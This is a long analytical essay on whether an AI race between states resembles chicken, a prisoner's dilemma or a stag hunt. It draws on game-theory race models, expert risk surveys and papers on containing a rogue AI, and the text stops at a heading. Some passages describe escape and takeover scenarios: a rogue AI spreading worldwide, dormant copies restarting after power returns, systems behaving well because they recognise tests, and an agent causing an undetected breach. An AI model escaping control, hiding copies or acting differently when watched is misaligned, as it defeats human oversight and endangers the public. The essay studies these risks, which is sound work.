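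*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, examines three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice if a dangerous AI had already spread around the world.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, where their electromagnetic pulses can wreck electronics. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take some 50 to 100 to cover the contiguous United States and roughly 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, so the data centres might survive while the power grid did not. The explosions would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers.

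Shutting down the internet would slow a rogue AI's spread, but the network has so many alternative routes that a complete shutdown is unlikely to work, and the attempt would cripple essential services. The remaining measure is to release a specialised AI to hunt the rogue one. Vermeer considers this speculative and warns that people might lose control of that AI too. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide.

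That conclusion applies to a late stage. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which might work if people acted before the system spread. Gruetzemacher bases a response plan on such measures in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). An advanced AI needs data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots to operate on a global scale, so people can stop it by taking these away. He proposes automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt a stock exchange, for accidents such as trading systems draining the financial markets faster than anyone can intervene. For a system that resists, he proposes steps of increasing severity, from isolating particular machines to shutting down national power supplies.

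This is the best case for thinking that people could contain some failures. A state that held back might then escape ruin, but it would hardly be safe. Gruetzemacher himself notes that removing a globally entrenched system would require either international coordination or violating other countries' sovereignty. Containment can also be a disaster, because losing digital infrastructure could break supply chains and losing electricity could endanger billions of people. Even then, dormant copies might survive on scattered devices and restart when the power came back.

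Governments could also prepare in advance. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an optimistic RAND paper on protecting critical infrastructure even from a superintelligence. Gruetzemacher also wants to protect this infrastructure, with defences that rest on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can get around. Examples include machines that obey only cryptographically authorised commands and switches that let people physically shut down energy plants.

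A state can build many of these defences at home, without its rival's cooperation. According to the essay, they would also help against a superintelligence controlled by a hostile state. If they worked, the third premise would be false and a cautious state could protect itself. But nobody has been able to test them against a superintelligence, and they have to be in place before the failure.

A final hope is that well-behaved AI systems elsewhere would contain a bad one. Delaney points out that there is no magic threshold for superintelligence and that the gap in capability is what matters. He argues that China is unlikely to end up powerless if its systems stay nearly as good as American ones. His argument is about American dominance, but it applies at least partly to a runaway American system, because defenders with good AI of their own could find its weaknesses, trace its copies and repair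 the damage.

This defence is weakest for the state that needs it most, because holding back may widen the gap and leave its safe but slower systems facing a more capable opponent. Rendall and colleagues add that an aligned system may not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones. It could also be easier to spread copies of a misaligned system everywhere than to find them all. But a modest lead might not overcome defenders who own nearly all the world's machines, so a state that delayed a few months for safety testing might lose little protection. How far behind a state would fall therefore matters as much as whether it holds back.

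### Recklessness without a foreign rival

Even if a failed project could ruin everyone, a state that held back might still be fairly safe if its rival then became careful. But the rival might not become careful, for several reasons.

Caution may not be enough to keep a single project from causing a catastrophe. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a developer with unlimited time and no competitors would still fail unless it waited until researchers had learned how. They therefore argue for stopping development altogether, and think governments could do this once leaders understood the danger.

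Developers can also misjudge the risk. They may conclude that a system is ready because it behaves well in tests, even though it may recognise that it is being tested. Rendall and colleagues worry that apparent success with earlier systems will make companies and governments complacent, just as decades without a nuclear war have made people complacent about deterrence. OpenAI made a simpler kind of misjudgement when it took two months to find the Medicare breach, because it did not know what its own agent had done.

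Even if China paused AI development, American companies would still compete with one another for customers and investors. Delaney notes that many independent private companies make the key decisions about American AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how companies that deploy AI may cut back on safeguards, such as limits on what a system can access, when these are costly or slow to develop. They feel this pressure partly because they expect early adopters to gain a lasting advantage.

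Some people might give up control of AI on purpose. The Singapore Consensus mentions deliberate decisions to release highly independent AI systems, and the safety report says some people may come to think that restrictions on AI are wrong. It is very uncertain how common such motives are, or whether anyone who has them could direct a frontier system.

A good reply to the point about domestic competition is that companies within one country, unlike states, have a government above them that can impose rules on all of them at once. If foreign rivalry is what stops the government from doing so, a rival's restraint would remove that obstacle. Rendall and colleagues report that the Trump administration justifies its promise to dismantle "unnecessary regulatory barriers" by the need to win against China.

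But a government that is free to regulate may choose not to, because it thinks the danger is science fiction, values the tax revenue, or is swayed by the companies. The Manhattan Project continued even after the rival German program had ended. So a project can be reckless without a foreign rival, though rivalry may well make recklessness more common.

### What experts think the odds are

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will destroy humanity. People in the field exchange personal guesses, which they call "p(doom)". Some use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Survey respondents at least answer questions with the same wording.

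The largest survey, from 2023, covered 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the wording of a question about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority gave much higher figures.

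Wording can affect answers to a question like this. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, gave researchers different versions of the question, and its *FAQ* reports a median answer of 5% for every version but one, which got 10%. Opinions also varied widely. The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Rendall and colleagues report that 40% saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

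Roussel and colleagues used these results to choose a 15% risk of catastrophe for a racing state in their model. They reasoned that a permanent loss of control is more likely than extinction, for which forecasts often centre on 5%. That seems sensible, but the 15% is their judgement, since the survey did not measure this risk.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several much higher estimates from people who work on the problem. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates can't be averaged because their time periods and conditions differ.

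People who speak up about extinction, or attend events about it, are also not a random sample. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among researchers who had answered nearly the same question. The organisers of the audience survey suggest self-selection as one likely reason for the difference, along with changes to the question and more than two years of progress in AI.

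IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that an earlier forecasting tournament produced a lower estimate, putting the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%. RAi UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when a survey let researchers describe their concerns in their own words, only 3% were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. This doesn't contradict the 2023 survey, because someone can think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about harms that are already happening.

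MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers questions over several rounds. The experts thought many AI risks could be catastrophic. IDM reports that 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns and 23.5% included the centralisation of power. Another of the top concerns, AI systems with dangerous capabilities, was included by 21.6%. So many experts who predict an AI catastrophe may be thinking of people misusing AI that works as intended.

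The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that expert opinion varies greatly, and it gives no probability of its own. It also says that governments may need to prepare well in advance for a risk whose likelihood, nature and timing are unusually unclear.

All these figures are less useful to a state deciding whether to hold back, because they describe the future that the respondents expect, in which several companies and at least two powerful states are developing AI at once. Respondents weren't asked how the risk would change if only one of those states raced. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% might think it would fall to 4% in that case, or to 1%.

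## What a second racer adds to the danger

The best case that catastrophe depends on both states racing accepts that one reckless project could ruin everyone. It holds that a project with no rival close behind would seldom be that reckless, so the risk would fall a long way if either state stopped. A second racer could make the difference in four ways:

- Each side cuts back on safety to keep up with the other.
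- A state with a comfortable lead can spend some of it on caution, but a close rival takes that lead away.
- Two projects give two chances for something to go wrong.
- A war over AI, or an attack meant to stop a project, needs an opponent.

### How rivalry makes each side less careful

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes racing as a willingness to give up some safety for a competitive advantage. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early model of how much safety competitors would give up.

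"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

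Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than letting an equally careful rival win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But with n teams, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The expected loss is therefore ε/n. Gain and loss balance when

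s = μ / (en)

If μ is at least as large as en, the teams choose total safety.

When μ (the importance of capability relative to safety in winning the race) and e (the enmity between teams) are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams' enmity is halved, both choose total safety and the risk disappears. A team with no competitors would also choose total safety, because it would win whatever it did. In this model, a single team's AI causes the disaster, but that AI would have been harmless if the team had no rival.

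Armstrong and colleagues do not work out what happens if one of two teams insists on total safety while the other remains free to cut corners, but this can be calculated from their assumptions, again with μ and e at 1. If the other team carries on exactly as before, it becomes more likely to win, and the risk falls only from 50% to about 44%. If it knows that its rival has become careful, its best choice is to be more careful too, with a safety level of about 0.82. The risk then falls to about 12%, so most of the benefit of one team's restraint comes from the other team's response.

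Two of the assumptions favour the view that catastrophe requires two racers. One is that a lone team gains nothing by hurrying, and the other is that any team can make its AI perfectly safe if it is willing to go slowly. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about alignment, the highest achievable safety level is far below 1, and removing the rival would remove only the risk that comes from haste.

### What a leader can do with its lead

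The model gives a different result if every team knows how capable the others are. Let Δ be the gap in capability between the best team and the runner-up. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the runner-up has to go slightly below s − Δ, so its payoff from winning is roughly s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is not worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

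With enmity (e) at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead supports a safety level of 0.6. This is a formal version of the argument that a state can stop to test its systems only if it is well ahead of its rival.

Fudenberg and Koh find something similar in a race that unfolds over time. In one of their equilibria, the leading firm races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can support, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. If the rival catches up while capabilities are only a little ahead of safety, both firms pause, but if capabilities are far ahead, both race.

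A simulation by Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, illustrates how a pause might reduce the danger. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A year of safety research reduces the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A few months' delay at the right moment could therefore reduce the danger considerably, although systems already in use remain dangerous during a pause. Gan chose the numbers as illustrations, not estimates.

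A lead helps only if the leader keeps it and uses it for safety. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that a rival could easily close the gap by stealing the leader's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. If a state needs a lead before it can be careful, it also has a reason to race for one. Its rival will reason the same way, and neither may ever feel far enough ahead to slow down.

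It is less clear whether rivals should know how far apart they are. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with two teams, μ at 2 and e at 1, the risk is zero if the teams know nothing about capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. Fudenberg and Koh find instead that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. In the older model, each team chooses once and can't respond to anything it learns later. States can keep watching each other and adjusting, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide for them.

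### When the least careful developer sets the risk

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the first AI can cause a disaster. In Polborn's model, every developer ends up with a working product. Each decides how tightly to restrict its AI, and looser restrictions make the AI more powerful but also more dangerous. If any developer loosens its restrictions past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe, so the risk depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions.

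A developer gains no safety by being stricter than its loosest rival. If it loosens its restrictions to match that rival's, the risk stays the same and its chance of winning goes up, so all the developers end up equally loose. How loose they are depends on the developer that values winning most, since it has the strongest reason to go further than the rest. Everyone dropping all restrictions is always an equilibrium, because no developer can then reduce the risk alone. Polborn focuses on the least dangerous equilibrium, reasoning that developers would naturally settle on it.

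In Polborn's numerical example, the risk rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. The chance of catastrophe in the least dangerous equilibrium is

1 / [1 + (N² / (N − 1)) × (1 + π/N) / (απ)]

Here N is the number of developers, π is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how reliably the more powerful AI wins. The table uses π = 0.1, so for a developer the loss from a catastrophe is ten times the value of winning.

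| Developers | Risk if power matters somewhat (α = 3) | Risk if power is nearly decisive (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

Two developers who fear catastrophe far more than they want to win may still accept a 42% chance of it. A single developer would win anyway, so it would keep its restrictions tight enough to be safe.

A race is most dangerous with two developers, as long as winning is worth no more than avoiding catastrophe. A small increase in power is most likely to decide the contest when there is only one opponent. With ten developers, a slight advantage matters less, but each developer still has just as much to lose from a catastrophe.

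Other models give different results for more than two racers. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, the firms devote more of it to speed and less to safety.

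For a contest between two states, the step from one competitor to two matters most. Polborn's model and Armstrong and colleagues' model both show risk rising at that step, but both assume that developers take risks only to beat a rival. A real developer without a rival would still want profits, medical discoveries or weapons sooner, so it would probably be more careful than a developer in a race but would still take some risk.

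### An experiment on falling behind

These models describe what rational competitors would do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to play a company developing a new technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units, and tied players shared it.

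Choosing Unsafe raised a player's risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the game. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups, and a player who chose Unsafe half the time faced half the maximum. But only the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback.

The results did not support the predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Participants with a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those with 60%, a difference of only 0.03 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Participants' taste for gambling, which the researchers measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. The group with a maximum risk of 10% differed from the other two by 0.34 and 0.32 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. The paper's regressions suggest that this group chose Unsafe more often, though one of its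 captions gives the opposite result.

The researchers then looked for patterns they had not predicted in 2,888 choices that 338 participants from 172 pairs made after the first round. The clearest was that players tended to match their opponent's previous choice. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. But copying may not be the reason, because reckless players may have ended up in the same pairs. When the researchers allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others, the effect of an opponent's Unsafe choice on a player who had just chosen Safe was less than half as large as in their main analysis and narrowly missed statistical significance.

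The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of switching to Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant, and only when the analysis controlled for the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. This suggests that a leader may not use its lead to be more cautious.

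The experiment also cannot show how much danger a second racer adds, because it had no comparison group of people developing the technology alone. And since a setback hit only the winner, one player's recklessness could never hurt the other. The results might be quite different if one player's setback wiped out both players' earnings.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game and extended it to races with up to five players. They found that some models became more reckless in larger groups and others did not. Models could often recite the rules while losing track of the race or miscalculating what a choice was worth, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how sensible competitors would act.

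### Two chances of failure

A second project might add danger even if rivalry did not change anyone's behaviour, because either project could cause a catastrophe. If each has a 10% chance of causing one and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 19%, slightly less than 20% because both might fail.

But failures of AI projects may well be related, because developers read the same research, train their systems in similar ways and rely on similar tests. Suppose each project's 10% risk comes entirely from the chance that a standard alignment method, which both use, doesn't work on very capable systems. Then either both projects fail or neither does, so the total risk is still 10%. The physicists' fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere was a shared risk of this kind. If half of each project's risk comes from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the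 total is about 14% or 15%.

The number of chances for catastrophe also depends on whether the race ends when somebody wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' model it does, so the losing team's AI never gets a chance to go wrong. In Polborn's model, two developers who are equally lax about safety are as dangerous as one, because the same unknown threshold determines whether each is safe. In both models, a second racer therefore adds danger only by changing how developers behave, not by adding a second chance of failure.

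Gan accounts for separate failures by letting a catastrophe start at any lab. When Gan adds labs and keeps the danger from each one fixed, every lab may devote less of its computing power to research, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Models that leave out separate failures may therefore understate the danger a second racer adds.

### War and other dangers

A nuclear power could attack another country's AI project without having a serious one of its own. Katzke and Futerman start from the belief, shared by many supporters of an American race, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, its rivals would have good reason to fear for their survival, because the new AI might disable their nuclear deterrents. They might attack the project before it was finished, hitting data centres or chip factories with cyberattacks,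 conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman name both Russia and China as states that might do this.

Their argument even implies that a second racer could make an attack less likely. They think the United States could avoid provoking an attack if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence would mean, if it kept its progress secret, or if China thought it had a good enough chance of winning the race itself. In the last case, China's own project would be a reason not to attack. But the race would have to be very close, leaving neither side time to spare for safety.

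Rendall and colleagues are less sure that states would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war with another over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

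They also describe how a race could lead to war without anyone planning an attack on an AI project. Governments can count planes and missiles, but they can't easily measure the military value of an AI system, so both sides might enter a conflict expecting to win. Racing would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker state that was falling further behind might even let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

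Katzke and Futerman also argue that a superintelligence would make a coup much easier, even if it did exactly what its owners wanted, because whoever controlled it would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. Such a coup could happen with a single project and no foreign rival, but a race would make it more likely by encouraging haste and secrecy.

| Danger | Does it need two racers? | What a second racer changes |
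|---|---|---|
| Losing control of an AI | No | Leaves less time for safety and may add another chance of failure |
| A few people taking power at home | No | Encourages haste and secrecy |
| A preventive attack | No, only a frightened rival | Raises tension, but may give the rival hope of winning without an attack |
| War through miscalculation | No, but it needs two armed states | Speeds up military automation and makes the balance of power harder to judge |
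| Being overtaken | Yes | Creates the danger |

Being overtaken is the only danger in the table that strictly requires two racers. It is also the least like the crash in a game of chicken, since one side wins and the other loses. A second racer mostly worsens the other dangers, which one project can create on its own.

### Rivals at home and rivals that help

If competition makes developers reckless, it can do so among labs in the same country. Gan's simulation has three competing labs and no foreign rival. When they race, they reach the end of the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power each may devote to research, they take 69 months and the risk is 4.1%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the simulation doesn't independently support either number.

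Gan then separates two reasons why the labs go so fast. Each wants to win the prize, and each ignores most of the harm that a catastrophe would do to the others. Gan removes these reasons in both possible orders and averages the results. The contest for the prize explains 65% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. This supports the view that rivalry causes much of the danger, but the rivals could all be American labs.

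When one lab holds back, its competitors slow down only partly, so the risk falls much less than it would under a rule that applied to every lab. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each lab still gains as much as before by going faster.

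Until a government imposes such a limit on its own companies, a foreign rival joins a race that is already under way. Models differ on whether an extra competitor raises or lowers the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' simplest case, going from three teams to four raises it from 67% to 75%. In Polborn's example with α at 3, the same change lowers it from 6.1% to 5.2% if the newcomer is no more eager to win than the others. If the newcomer values winning twice as much, the risk rises to 9.7%, because the most eager competitor sets the pace for everyone. A hostile state might well be more eager to win than another company, so a foreign rival could add considerable danger even to a crowded domestic race.

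A second project could also make the world safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a cautious public project can help in some circumstances. A government project that put safety ahead of speed could encourage private developers to be more careful, according to an article about the paper by UChicago Harris (2026). A firm that convincingly commits to going slowly can have the same effect. These projects help because they are not racing. A state can therefore hold back without giving up AI, and it may do more good as a careful competitor than by leaving the field.

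A1: A racing rival might even reduce the danger, because its AI could help contain a runaway system from the first project. If the two projects were roughly equal, it would also be harder for either to dominate the world. But the rival's AI could contain the first system only if it were still under control. That is less likely if both countries have been cutting corners, and less likely still if their systems share a flaw. A careful project that had stayed close behind would be a better check than one that had raced.

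### Four ways the risks can combine

How much a second racer matters depends on how its risk combines with the risk that is already there. Suppose a lone racer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both states. There are four main patterns:

- **The second racer adds nothing.** The total stays at 10%. This happens if both projects would succeed or fail for the same reason, such as a flaw in a method they both use. It also happens if the leader would be just as reckless without a rival and its AI is the only one that matters.
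- **It adds as much as the first.** The total is about 20%. Each project has its own chance of an accident, and neither becomes more or less careful because of the other.
- **It adds more than the first.** The total is well above 20%, because each side cuts back on safety to beat the other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lone corner-cutter that knows its rival is careful creates a 12% risk, while two competing teams create a 50% risk. Russell's drivers are the extreme case, since one driver who keeps going is harmless and all the danger comes from the second.
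- **It subtracts.** The total is below 10%. The second project would have to prevent more disasters than it causes, for example by containing an AI that has escaped from the first.

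## What a lone racer's risk does to the ranking of outcomes

A state whose rival is already racing should join only if the gain is worth the danger it adds. If a second racer adds no danger, the state should race too, however bad the catastrophe would be. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a model with this feature for RAND in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Changing just one of its assumptions can produce all four games.

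### RAND's model of the race

In the model, two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the report defines as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses either to restrain, which means keeping to a baseline pace, or to race, which means going faster and takes resources away from reducing risk. A country that restrains slows down but doesn't stop, because one of the two always builds AGI in the end.

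The country that builds the technology first gets a prize worth A. The other gets B, which is normally smaller, from using it later. If both race or both hold back, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the other still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country races, both suffer the same harm c, even if the country that held back comes first. This harm includes misuse of AI and war between great powers as well as loss of control.

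The four payoffs are therefore

R = (A + B)/2

T = (1 − x)A + xB − c

S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

P = (A + B)/2 − c

Racing against a restrained rival raises a country's chance of coming first from one half to 1 − x. Racing against a racer raises it from x to one half. The increase is the same in both cases, and coming first instead of second is worth A − B. So the racing advantage, which is what a country gains by racing before anyone counts the catastrophe, is

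k = (1/2 − x)(A − B)

In terms of R, the other three payoffs are T = R + k − c, S = R − k − c, and P = R − c.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so that k is 2 and R is 6. If c is 1, the payoffs are T = 7, R = 6, P = 5 and S = 3, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, they are R = 6, T = 5, P = 3 and S = 1, which is a stag hunt (Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game). The game changes where c equals k.

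Abraham and colleagues conclude from this that if the United States and China both think the advantage of being first outweighs the risk, an agreement to go slowly will probably fail, because each would gain by breaking it. If both think the risk is greater, an agreement could hold, but each would need a way to check that the other was keeping to it.

Neither case is chicken, because a country in this model never does better by yielding to a racer. Yielding would be better only if S were higher than P, but P − S is always k. The cost c doesn't affect this difference, because a country facing a racer bears it either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this the "cancellation effect". Raising c from 3 to 3,000 would make both countries much keener to avoid a race, but once one of them was racing, the other would still gain 2 by joining in.

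An appendix to the RAND report lists conditions for chicken. Restraint would have to make a country more likely to come first, and either second place would have to be worth more than first or the cost of racing would have to be negative. Making second place worth more doesn't produce chicken, because racing would make a country more likely to come second and so would still be the better choice.

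A negative cost would mean that haste benefits everybody. Each country might then want to do the opposite of what the other does, as in chicken, but both would prefer that they both race rather than both hold back, which is the reverse of their preference in chicken. Abraham and colleagues consider these conditions unrealistic for AGI.

The model excludes chicken because it assumes that two racers make a catastrophe no more likely than one does. That assumption is open to question. The report lists it among the model's limitations and notes that the game would change if it were false.

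### Separate harms for one racer and two

Abraham and colleagues leave that change to future work. It requires only replacing c with two numbers, and the results below follow from their payoffs once it is made. Let c1 be the harm from one racer, which is the expected cost of catastrophe to each state when exactly one of them races. Let c2 be the harm from two racers. Both are averages over what might happen, so a 10% chance of losing 30 counts as 3. The payoffs become

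T = R + k − c1

S = R − k − c1

P = R − c2

If the rival restrains, a state that races gains k and creates a harm of c1. Racing pays if c1 is below k.

If the rival races, the state faces a harm of c1 even when it holds back. If the state races too, it gains k but the harm rises to c2, so it does better by racing if c2 − c1 is less than k.

| | Joining a racer adds less than k | Joining a racer adds more than k |
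|---|---|---|
| A lone racer's harm is less than k | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| A lone racer's harm is more than k | Stag hunt | Harmony |

*Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*, a paper on the evolution of cooperation, sorts two-player games by the same two comparisons.

The full rankings also match the expected order, except when a second racer makes the world safer by more than k. In that case, a state would rather race alongside its rival than race alone, so P ranks above T. The best replies are still those of a stag hunt, because each state wants to do what the other does.

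### What has to be true for the game to be chicken

In chicken, a lone racer's harm must be less than k, while the harm that a second racer adds must be more than k:

c1 < k < c2 − c1

This is possible only if c2 is more than twice c1, meaning that the second racer adds more harm than the first. A lone racer can still do some harm, as in the earlier example with risks of 10% and 50%.

Doubling the harm is not enough to make the game chicken, because k must also fall between the harm the first racer adds and the harm the second adds. Suppose c1 is 1 and c2 is 4. With k at 2, the game is chicken. If the prize for coming first rises from 10 to 18, k rises to 4 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, since joining a racer now gains 4 and adds only 3 in harm. If the prize stays at 10 but racing makes less difference to who wins, with x at 0.4, then k is 0.8 and the game is harmony. The AI is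 equally dangerous in all three cases, so two people who agree about the danger can still disagree about which game it is because one thinks the prize is bigger.

If the second racer adds exactly as much harm as the first, a state does best to race when c1 is below k and to restrain when c1 is above k, whatever its rival does. The only possible games are then the prisoner's dilemma and harmony.

This is an instance of a general result about shared goods. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (Hauert and McAvoy, 2024) studies groups whose members can each give something up to add to a good that benefits everyone. Here the shared good is safety, and a state contributes by restraining, at a loss of k to itself. The first state to restrain removes c2 − c1 of the harm, and the second removes the remaining c1. If both contributions are worth the same, a property known as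 "equal gains from switching", each state has one best choice whatever the other does. The game can be chicken if the first contribution is worth more than the second, or a stag hunt if the second is worth more.

*Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) gives a numerical example in its discussion of problems such as disease control and pollution. The first country to contribute creates a benefit of 3 for each country, a second contribution adds 1, and contributing costs 2. This is a game of chicken with the same numbers as the AI example where c1 is 1 and c2 is 4. In another of the paper's examples, the first unit that each country gives adds 2 and still costs 2. If neither country can give more than one unit, neither gains or loses by changing its choice, so every combination of choices is an equilibrium. In the AI race, this corresponds to the point where all four games meet,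 with c1 at 2 and c2 at 4.

Yielding in chicken helps the rival more than it helps the state that yields. With harms of 1 and 4, a state that yields in a joint race raises its own payoff from 2 to 3 and its rival's from 2 to 7. Hauert and McAvoy observe that refusing to cooperate here is an act of spite, since the player accepts a loss to inflict a larger one. If a government would willingly give up 1 to deny its rival 5, these payoffs are wrong because they omit how much it minds the rival's success. With that included, the game may not be chicken.

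Two equal and independent chances of failure always combine to less than double the risk of one, as in the earlier example of 10% and 19%. So if every catastrophe is equally bad, separate chances of failure can't meet the doubling condition on their own, and the race can't be a game of chicken. To meet it, the danger must grow when both states race, for example because each cuts back on safety to beat the other. The earlier figures from Armstrong and colleagues' model, 12% when one side cuts corners and 50% when both do, would easily meet the condition.

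A risk above 50% can't double, so anyone who thinks a lone racer would probably cause a catastrophe can't also think the race is a game of chicken, unless a catastrophe caused by two racers would be much worse than one caused by one. It is hard to see how it could be much worse if the catastrophe is human extinction.

### The same prize with five pairs of harms

Throughout the table, A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so k is 2. Joint restraint is worth 6, racing alone 8 − c1, restraining alone 4 − c1, and a joint race 6 − c2.

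| Harm from one racer (c1) | Harm from two racers (c2) | T | R | S | P | Game | Best reply to a racer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | Chicken | Restrain |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 | Chicken | Restrain |
| 1.5 | 3 | 6.5 | 6 | 2.5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma | Race |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 3 | Stag hunt | Race |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 | Harmony | Restrain |

With harms of 0 and 4, the AI race is a game of chicken, like the driving story. As in the earlier example with percentage risks, it remains chicken when a lone racer is somewhat dangerous, but becomes a prisoner's dilemma when a second racer adds less harm than k.

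In both the stag hunt and harmony rows, a lone racer causes a harm of 3, and a state that restrains alone gets 1. Joining the race adds no further harm in the stag hunt, so the state can raise its payoff to 3, but in harmony joining doubles the harm and lowers its payoff to 0. "One reckless project could ruin us all" is true in both games, so a government that knew only this would not know whether to race.

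The state would still know that a rival with the same payoffs would prefer not to race against a state that holds back, because in both rows racing alone is worth less than joint restraint. A rival that races anyway has misjudged the danger, values the prize more than the table's payoffs reflect, or fears that the other state is about to race.

### When the lone racer becomes more dangerous

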